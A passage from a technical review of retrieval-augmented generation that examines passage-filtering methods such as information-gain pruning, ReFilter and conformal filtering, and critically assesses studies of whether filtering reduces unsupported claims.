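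But a passage can make the generator more certain without supporting the correct answer. Suppose the question is when Bong Joon-ho was born, the answer is one token, and K is 2. Without a passage, the generator is evenly split between 1969 and 1970, so its uncertainty is 1. A passage that gives the correct year, 1969, raises that year's probability to 0.95 and lowers uncertainty to about 0.29. A passage that wrongly gives 1970 does the same for 1970. Both passages have an information gain of about 0.71, so the filter keeps both.

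Filtering by this measure can also remove a passage needed for the answer. If the question is instead about the birth year of *Parasite*'s director, the passage naming him may leave the generator's uncertainty about the year unchanged. Its gain would be zero, and the filter would drop it. Song and colleagues acknowledge both limits, describing the gain as a measure of usefulness rather than truth and noting that scoring passages one at a time ignores how they work together.

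The prompt lengths suggest that pruning often removed every passage. In the unfiltered tests, going from one passage to five added about 620 tokens, or 155 per passage, so a prompt with no passage would have about 60 tokens. With a limit of one passage and a threshold of 0.05, the average prompt had 115 tokens, which implies that only about 35% of the questions still had a passage. For the other 65%, the generator must have answered from memory, although its instructions were to use only the documents.

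F1 rose from 0.221 to 0.312 in that test, the largest gain from pruning with this retriever. Much of that gain may therefore have come from switching retrieval off, as with the NLI filter on StrategyQA. Song and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a generator without passages, so it can't show how much. They also didn't count unsupported answers, which by definition include any answer written without passages.

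Results on questions with relevance labels fit this explanation. Song and colleagues used labels for 2,724 questions from Natural Questions to calculate NDCG, which is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. With up to five passages, pruning lowered NDCG from 0.082 to 0.046, while F1 rose from 0.230 to 0.268. They take this as evidence that relevance and usefulness differ. The drop in NDCG also means that the filter was removing many passages that people had judged relevant.

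### Weighting words instead of removing passages

*ReFilter* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator the retrieved passages as vectors instead of as text in the prompt. A small encoder turns each token of the passages into a vector. A gate compares each vector with the generator's internal state and gives the token a weight between 0 and 1. ReFilter multiplies this weight by a learned weight for the token's position, adds up the weighted vectors, and mixes the result into the generator's internal values at one of its layers. An irrelevant passage stays in the mixture, but its tokens should get weights near zero.

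Training adjusts the encoder and the gate so that the generator predicts the correct answer, with a small penalty for high weights. As with FILCO, the criterion is usefulness, so a token gets a high weight if it helps the generator predict the answer. In one example, ReFilter gives the correct answer, "Iraq", consistently high weights. This shows that the gate finds the answer string, but not that the surrounding text supports the answer.

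The table compares ReFilter with pasting the passages into the prompt. The scores are average F1, in percent, on four question sets.

| Generator | Passages in the prompt | ReFilter, trained on the same question set | ReFilter, trained on general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.95 | 27.88 | 25.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.32 | 36.90 | 33.27 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.68 | 25.22 | 21.38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.26 | 37.10 | 34.18 |

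ReFilter did better with every generator when it had trained on questions from the same set as the test questions. Some of that gain may come from practice with such questions, since the system in the first column had no training. After training on general data, ReFilter did better with two of the generators and very slightly worse with the other two. It also lost less accuracy than the other methods when the researchers replaced one-third or two-thirds of the retrieved text with irrelevant medical articles.

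ReFilter's results cover only F1 and accuracy, so its effect on unsupported claims is unknown. It would also make such claims harder to trace. An operator can read the passages an ordinary filter leaves in the prompt, but ReFilter gives the generator a blend of all the passages, and the weights are the only record of which text mattered.

### Keeping a set share of the relevant text

The thresholds so far were chosen because they worked in tests. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the threshold with conformal prediction, the statistical method behind conformal factuality. It sets the threshold low enough to keep relevant text, whereas conformal factuality sets it high enough to delete false claims.

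The program cuts documents into snippets of about 500 characters and gives each one a distance from the question, with lower meaning more relevant. The distance is 1 minus either the cosine similarity of the embeddings or a relevance rating from GPT-4o. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, labels which snippets in a calibration set support an answer to their question. The rule for the threshold is the same as in conformal factuality. With n such snippets, sorted from the lowest distance to the highest, and an accepted loss of α, the program takes the distance at position

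⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

For a new question, the filter keeps every snippet whose distance is at or below that cutoff. If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, it keeps a relevant snippet with probability at least 1 − α.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that the filter met its targets in tests on two collections and reduced the retrieved text by a factor of two to three. For one collection, NeuCLIR, they also had Llama 3.3 70B write answers and scored them with ARGUE F1, which compares an answer with facts that people had listed for the question.

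| Relevant snippets to keep | Embeddings: F1 | Embeddings: text removed | GPT-4o: F1 | GPT-4o: text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 | 0% |
| At least 95% | 0.72 | 22.2% | 0.71 | 46.5% |
| At least 90% | 0.70 | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% |
| At least 80% | 0.68 | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% |

The best scores came from the settings that removed the least text. Chakraborty and colleagues call these settings "strict", meaning strict about keeping relevant text. The reductions in the table correspond to factors of 1.3 to 2.4.

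The improvements at 95% and 90% were statistically significant but small. With GPT-4o's ratings, the filter removed almost the same amount of text at 90% as at 80%, and F1 was 0.70 in one case and 0.68 in the other. That gap is twice the size of the improvement at 90%. A single F1 score also can't show whether the answers had fewer unsupported claims or just covered more of the listed facts. The choice of snippets may not have mattered either, since a shorter prompt might help by itself. Testing that requires removing the same amount of text at random.

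The guarantee covers only snippets that Llama labelled as relevant, and people checked only a tenth of those labels. It also holds only on average across questions, so the filter can keep nearly all the relevant snippets for one question and lose most of them for another. With embeddings, the method applies a single similarity cut-off, chosen by calibration, to every question. When Chakraborty and colleagues tried an ordinary cut-off of 0.50, the share of relevant snippets it kept averaged 76% per question, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Calibrating the cut-off would raise that average but wouldn't remove the differences between questions.

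### Losing one of several needed passages

A high survival rate for single passages can mean a much lower one for complete answers. Suppose a three-hop question needs three passages, and a filter keeps each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it keeps all three is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If the filter keeps each needed passage with a probability of 0.9, it turns a sufficient set of three passages into an insufficient one about 27% of the time. To keep all three 90% of the time, it would have to keep each with a probability of about 0.965, which means removing less text. For a four-hop question, the probability of keeping all four passages at the 0.9 rate is 0.66.

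The losses are unlikely to be independent. The probability of keeping all three passages could be as high as 0.9 if the filter tends to lose them on the same questions, and it is 0.7 if the filter never loses more than one at a time.

The average survival rate also doesn't show which passages are most at risk. The first passage in a chain usually shares words with the question, while a later one may share almost none. In the *Parasite* example, the birth-year passage mentions neither the film nor the word "director", so a filter based on similarity would probably drop it first. Even with an average survival rate of 0.9, a filter could lose passages like this far more than a tenth of the time.

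A sufficiency check after the filter would catch some of these losses, and the system could then restore the dropped passages or search again. Scoring the passages as a set would prevent more of them, but none of these filters selects passages that way. The NLI test by Yoran and colleagues reads all the retrieved text together, but accepts or rejects it as a whole.

### False passages that pass the test

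A filter for support doesn't check whether a passage is true, and it can make a false one more influential. Suppose the search for the birth year of *Parasite*'s director returns three passages:

- Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*
- Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969
- the director of *Parasite* was born in 1970

The third passage is false, but it is the only one that answers the question by itself. On the 0–3 scale that Ghosh and colleagues used for answer support, it would get a 3, while each of the true passages might get a 1. A filter that requires at least a 2 would leave only the false passage, so the generator would answer "1970" and cite a passage that fully supports it.

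Without the filter, the three passages conflict, and a careful model could report both years or abstain. Song and colleagues suggest pairing their filter with limits on which sources to trust and a check that the remaining passages agree. That check wouldn't help here, because only one passage remains after filtering. To detect the conflict, it would have to run before the filter, on everything the search returned.

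## Controlled tests of whether filtering reduces unsupported claims

A support filter removes passages that don't help, but it also shortens the prompt and sometimes drops a passage the answer needs, which may lead the model to abstain. Any of these changes could lower the number of unsupported claims, so a test of filtering has to separate their effects.

### What a fair test needs

The retriever, the generator and the instructions should be the same with and without the filter. The test also needs a control that removes the same number of passages as the filter, but without regard to support. If the control reduces unsupported claims just as much, the filter's choice of passages made no difference.

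Researchers also have to count unsupported claims directly, because accuracy can barely change while support gets much worse. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives an example from training rather than filtering. A medical model trained with rewards for staying faithful to its evidence had a fabrication rate of 4.7%. When the researchers retrained it without those rewards, the rate rose to 28.5%, but accuracy fell only from 75.12% to 74.80%.

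A fair test of filtering also records refusals and lost content. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) used conformal factuality to delete claims from GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions. At a target of 95%, the share of remaining answers that were fully supported rose from 65.33% to 89.14%, but only 17.23% of the questions still had an answer. Per 100 questions, the number of fully supported answers fell from about 65 to 15 (0.1723 × 0.8914 ≈ 0.154), and the number of answers that were not fully supported fell from about 35 to 2. In a similar experiment on multi-hop systems, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that between 9.70% and 51.40% of answers had any content left. Both methods delete claims, but a filter that removes passages can cause a similar loss by leaving the model with too little to answer from.

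Evaluator errors can also make shorter answers look better. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* tested 138 answers that people had judged free of hallucinations. Cutting each one down to the part that answered the question more than halved the rate at which an automatic judge wrongly flagged them. A filter that shortens answers could lower the hallucination count in the same way.

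The judge that checks whether claims are supported has to read the same text as the generator. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared ordinary RAG with a wiki that a language model had compiled. At first, the sources seemed to support 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims and 18.9% of RAG's. But a program had shortened the passages shown to the judge for 128 of the 132 cited RAG claims and for none of the wiki's. With full passages, the result reversed, and the sources supported 47.3% of all RAG claims and 31.6% of all wiki claims, counting claims without a citation as unsupported.

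After filtering, the prompt contains only some of the passages the search returned. Suppose a filter drops a passage that says a company is headquartered in Zurich, and the model names Zurich from memory. The dropped passage supports the claim, but the remaining ones don't. Checking the answer against the filtered prompt tests whether the model kept to what it read, while checking it against everything retrieved tests whether the search found support. The two checks can give different counts of unsupported claims, so researchers need to specify which count they report.

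### How much a shorter prompt helps

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested whether filtering helps by removing distractors or by shortening the prompt. They ran two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four question sets, using prompts of about 131,000 tokens that included the gold passage. In one series, the rest of the text was 80% distractors and 20% random passages, and they removed distractors step by step until 27,000 tokens remained. The other series started with 20% distractors and 80% random passages, and they removed random passages.

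Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series as the prompts were shortened to 47,000 tokens, and diverged only below that length. At 27,000 tokens, distractors made up 3% of the other text in the first series and 97% in the second, and accuracy was higher in the first. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from filtering comes from shortening the prompt.

The comparison isn't fully matched, because the two series started with opposite mixtures. The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment by shortening the prompts while keeping the share of distractors fixed at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy improved along much the same curve in all three cases.

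Their explanation is that a few distractors are enough to draw most of the model's attention away from the gold passage. A language model divides its attention among the tokens in the prompt, and the shares add up to 1. If p is the proportion of distractors in the other text, the gold passage's share is

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the pull of the other text if it contains no distractors, b is its pull if it is all distractors, and c is the pull of the question and instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a distractor token had on average about 340 times the pull of a token from repeated filler sentences. If b = 340a and a is large enough that the 1 and c are negligible, cutting distractors from 80% to 40% of the other text only doubles the gold passage's share, while cutting them from 10% to zero multiplies it by about 35. A filter that misses a few distractors may therefore achieve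 little.

The formula describes attention, and accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to it. The prompts were also far longer than the five to twenty passages that many RAG systems use. They always contained the gold passage, so the filter could never remove the answer. Gao and colleagues measured only accuracy.

Distractors can lower accuracy without making a prompt longer. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in a set that was sufficient to answer the question, and accuracy dropped clearly when the changed document conflicted with the answer. This experiment also measured only accuracy.

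### A filter compared with random removal

In August 2026, Ghosh and colleagues published the test that comes closest to meeting these requirements. They used 18 topics from the TREC 2025 RAG track. For each, they took results from the retriever that had scored best on other topics under ordinary relevance judgements.

The filter removed passages that GPT-4.1 had graded below 2 for answer support, then refilled the prompt with lower-ranked passages that had passed, up to 20 passages or 12,000 tokens. For each passage the filter removed, the control removed one with a similar relevance grade, rank and length where possible, then refilled the prompt from the ranked list in order. Ghosh and colleagues made 20 random versions of the control for each topic and averaged their scores.

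Suppose eight of the first 20 passages fail the support criterion. The filter replaces them with the next eight that pass, which may be far down the list. The control removes eight comparable passages at random and replaces them with those ranked 21st to 28th. Because both versions refill the prompt under the same limits, prompt length is unlikely to explain a difference between them. However, the comparison also leaves out any benefit a filter would get from shortening the prompt.

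Ghosh and colleagues don't report results for the unfiltered passages. This is a serious gap because a filter can beat random removal and still be worse than no filter if both remove useful evidence.

The human annotations suggest that the filter did remove useful evidence. Two people, who did not know what the filter had decided, labelled passages by whether they contained evidence for an answer:

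| Passages | Number | With evidence, first annotator | With evidence, second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the filter, removed by the control | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Removed by the filter, kept by the control | 15 | 11 | 12 |

Ghosh and colleagues take this to confirm that the filter preferentially keeps evidence. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only two or three passages. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.33 for the first annotator and p = 0.60 for the second, so the difference could easily be chance. The annotators also compared the filter with only one of the 20 random versions.

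One reason for the small difference is that the grader was too strict. In a separate sample of 60 passages, half chosen because three language models disagreed about them, GPT-4.1 agreed with one annotator on 73.3% of passages and with the other on 68.3%. Both annotators found evidence in all 16 passages that all three models had accepted. But one also found it in 10 of the 14 passages that all three had rejected, and the other in 11.

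The experiment is therefore a weak test of filtering for support in general. In the annotated sample, about three-quarters of the passages the filter removed had evidence, so the filtered and random prompts may have differed little in how much evidence they contained. A more accurate filter might have had a larger effect.

### What the evaluators measured

TREC lists facts that a good answer to each topic should contain, and marks the most important ones as *vital*. The main outcome was the share of vital facts that an answer fully stated. An evaluator model checks which facts are in the answer.

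This score measures how complete an answer is. If a topic has ten vital facts and the answer states six, it scores 0.6. Adding or removing invented statements doesn't change the score. Ghosh and colleagues do not report the number of unsupported claims.

They had two models evaluate the same answers:

| Evaluator | Filter minus random removal | 95% interval | Topics where the filter did better |
|---|---|---|---|
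| Qwen3-30B | +0.0289 | +0.0051 to +0.0518 | 13 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.0003 | −0.0162 to +0.0173 | 8 of 18 |

Even the larger estimate is a modest gain, equal to about 0.6 more vital facts per answer for a topic with 20. A true gain of around 0.01 would be consistent with both intervals.

The evaluators also disagreed about individual topics. Their estimates of the filter's effect had a correlation of 0.258 across topics, and they agreed on whether the filter helped or hurt in only 8 of the 18. The researchers had planned to use Qwen as the main evaluator and Claude as a check. If they had used Qwen alone, they would have reported a statistically significant improvement.

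A strict form of citation recall, which depends on whether citations support the answer, was the measure closest to support. It did not reliably improve, even with Qwen as the evaluator. The share of all listed facts that the answers fully stated did not reliably improve either, so the gain was limited to the vital facts.

Ghosh and colleagues also didn't report refusals. Their main prompt told the generator, Gemma3-27B, to point out requested information that the passages did not support. Filtering might make such statements rarer by supplying the missing information, or more common if the filter is bad. The score for vital facts can't show whether an answer acknowledged missing information or made it up.

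The measured drop in hallucinations can depend heavily on which model judges the answers. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that rewrites unsupported claims in finished answers, using three models as judges. The share of answers labelled as hallucinated fell by 28.38 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 20.85 with Llama, and 1.53 with Gemma.

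### Choosing a retriever by answer support

Judgements of support could also help developers choose a better retriever, which would make filtering less necessary. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 11 retrieval systems from the TREC track, at most one per team. They used some of the topics to rank the systems, once by ordinary relevance and once by answer support. They then compared the answers produced with each ranking's top system on the remaining topics.

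The test used two prompts. The *standard* prompt told the model to answer as fully as the passages allowed, cite every factual statement and identify gaps. The *coverage* prompt added instructions to include more distinct facts, keep claims small and represent disagreement between passages. The table shows how much choosing by answer support changed the score for vital facts.

| Prompt | Evaluated by Qwen | Evaluated by Claude |
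|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.0065 | +0.0018 |
| Coverage | +0.0583 | +0.0324 |

Both gains were statistically significant with the coverage prompt, but there was no reliable effect with the standard prompt, even though the two criteria chose different retrievers in four of five rounds. The benefit of better evidence may therefore depend on whether the instructions lead the model to use it, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

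The result with the coverage prompt is stronger than the filtering result in that both evaluators found it, but it still measures completeness. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat this prompt as secondary, because it had lowered the score for vital facts by 0.027 on four trial topics.

They then tested whether a retriever's score on a topic predicts the quality of the answer. They fitted a linear model to 17 of the topics, used it to predict answer quality on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. They measured accuracy with R²:

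R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and below 0 for one that does worse than guessing the mean. With the standard prompt and Qwen as the evaluator, R² was −0.073 for ordinary relevance and −0.080 for answer support. It was negative in all 60 linear models tested, which covered different prompts, generators, judges and evaluators.

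These values look worse than they are, because a model that ignored retrieval and predicted the average of the other 17 topics would score between 0 and about −0.12. Leaving out a topic always moves the average away from that topic's value. The retrieval scores may still contain a little information about which system does better on a given topic. But they didn't predict answer quality on new topics, and replacing relevance with answer support didn't help.

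### Other tests that measured support

Several other teams have measured citations, faithfulness or unsupported answers with and without some form of selection. They tested quite different methods.

In *PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025), GPT-4o splits a multi-hop question into smaller ones. It then removes irrelevant sentences from the candidate passages and, in a separate step, adds back any that the answer still needs. It repeats these two steps up to three times.

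*Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups similar passages and takes at most one from each group, choosing the most useful combination that fits in 1,500 tokens. This selects for relevance and variety rather than support. A second component uses an NLI model to guide the generator towards statements that the passages entail.

In *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a draft from all the passages and a separate short answer from each passage it considers helpful. An NLI model removes unsupported statements from both, and the generator combines the rest into a final answer. The original passages stay in the prompt for this last step, so the method filters the model's statements but not the passages.

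*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares ordinary semantic search with reranking and other ways of choosing passages. The table lists these tests alongside the two that used graded filters, one by Ghosh and colleagues and one by Chakraborty and colleagues, who used a conformal filter.

| Test | Outcome | Control | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
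| Ghosh and colleagues | Vital facts stated in full | Matched random removal | 18 topics | +0.0289 or −0.0003, depending on the evaluator |
| Nahid and Rafiei, HotpotQA | Unsupported answers, labelled by hand | All candidate passages | 100 questions | 37% → 24% |
| Nahid and Rafiei, MuSiQue | Unsupported answers, labelled by hand | All candidate passages | 100 questions | 48% → 37% |
| Xu and colleagues, selection only | Citation precision | Top-ranked passages | 7,556 questions | 0.52 → 0.58 |
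| Qian and colleagues, NLI check | Citation F1 | Same system without the check | 948 questions | 68.91 → 77.73 |
| Qian and colleagues, evidence selection | Citation F1 | Same system without this stage | 948 questions | 75.43 → 77.73 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | ARGUE F1, based on listed facts | All retrieved snippets | NeuCLIR topics | 0.69 → 0.68–0.72 |
| *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reranking | Absence of contradictions | Semantic search without reranking | Biomedical questions | 0.897 → 0.902, within the margin of error |

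Only Ghosh and colleagues compared the answers a model gave after filtering with those it gave after retrieved text was removed at random. In the other tests, a shorter prompt or a different search could account for some of the change.

Nahid and Rafiei provide the most direct evidence that selecting evidence can reduce unsupported answers, because they counted such answers by hand. But their samples are small. Treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the reduction of roughly 0 to 26 percentage points on HotpotQA and −3 to 25 on MuSiQue. They used the same questions in both conditions, so a paired analysis might give narrower intervals.

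Their method removed 73.3% of the text on HotpotQA, so the shorter prompt may have helped. The generator could also reply "Not Answerable", and the researchers don't report how often it did. More refusals would lower the count, but they probably don't explain the whole reduction, because refusing more often wouldn't have produced so many more correct answers. In their larger sets of 500 questions, exact matches rose from 44.2% to 54.2% on HotpotQA and from 19.8% to 31.2% on MuSiQue.

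Nahid and Rafiei judged each answer against the evidence in its own prompt. This makes the test harder for the filtered version, because a claim counts as unsupported if the filter dropped the sentence that supports it. But annotators can more easily overlook support in ten or twenty full passages than in a few sentences, which would make the unfiltered version look worse than it was.

Xu and colleagues' selection step raised the share of exact matches from 25.8% to 34.5%, but improved citation precision only from 0.52 to 0.58. They conclude that better retrieval doesn't by itself stop a generator from making ungrounded claims. Their baseline and full system seem to have used different searches, so part of each gain may have come from the search rather than the selection step.

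Citation precision was 0.82 with the NLI-guided generator and no selection. This suggests that checking claims during writing improves support more than choosing better passages does. But the same NLI model guided the generator and scored the citations, so the generator could learn to write statements that this model scores as supported. The selection step didn't use this model, so its smaller gain doesn't have this problem.

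*Insider Knowledge* (2026) gives a clear example of this circularity. Filtering citations raised an automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, but the filter resembled the evaluator's procedure. In another TREC track, a filter based on expected facts made no significant difference to support (0.166 against 0.173).

Qian and colleagues' check also resembles their measure, citation F1, because both rely on NLI. Some of the gain of nearly nine points may therefore come from errors that the check and the score share. But when they used DeepSeek-R1 for the check instead of the NLI model on 200 questions, citation F1 was 79.22, compared with 80.05 for the NLI model. A very different checker did almost as well, so shared errors are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

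The results also show that a filter can improve support with little effect on accuracy. Removing the NLI check barely changed the share of correct answers found in the responses (41.63% with it, 41.59% without). Removing the evidence selection stage lowered this share to 38.57%, but citation F1 fell by only 2.3 points. In this system, evidence selection mostly made answers more complete, while the NLI check mostly improved the citations.

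On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, the full system's citation scores were 8 to 21 points higher than a basic prompt's across all five models tested. But its answers covered fewer of the expected claims with every model, a drop of 1.4 to 2.2 points from 11–16%. Deleting unsupported statements may also have removed some useful content.

The biomedical result is weaker evidence of no effect than it appears. The faithfulness score counts only claims that contradict the passages, so an answer can add any number of claims the passages don't mention without lowering its score. With no passages, the model scored 0.978, higher than with any retrieval method, because there was nothing to contradict. Reranking could have changed the number of unsupported claims without affecting this score.

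*Faithful in Steps* (2026) reports that systems that rerank passages and keep the top five had better citations than systems that rely on prompting or add citations afterwards. The comparison is between whole systems, so the difference may not come from filtering.

### Filters tested only on answer accuracy

For many of the filters described earlier, researchers measured only whether the answers were correct or how well they matched a reference. These filters include Yoran and colleagues' NLI test with back-off, FILCO, information gain pruning and ReFilter.

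Chen and colleagues, who developed ReFilter, tested how its token weights affect answer scores. The average score was 25.22 with the weights. It fell by 3.03 points when they removed the weights and by 1.11 points when they weighted whole chunks instead of single tokens.

Xu and colleagues compared FILCO, Self-RAG and Corrective RAG on the same six question sets, again measuring accuracy. Average exact match was 33.7% for FILCO, 32.2% for Self-RAG and 34.3% for Corrective RAG, compared with 25.8% for ordinary RAG. They measured citation precision only for ordinary RAG and versions of their own system.

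Some of these filters may have increased unsupported answers while improving accuracy. Back-off and information gain pruning, for example, seem to have left the model to answer many questions from memory.
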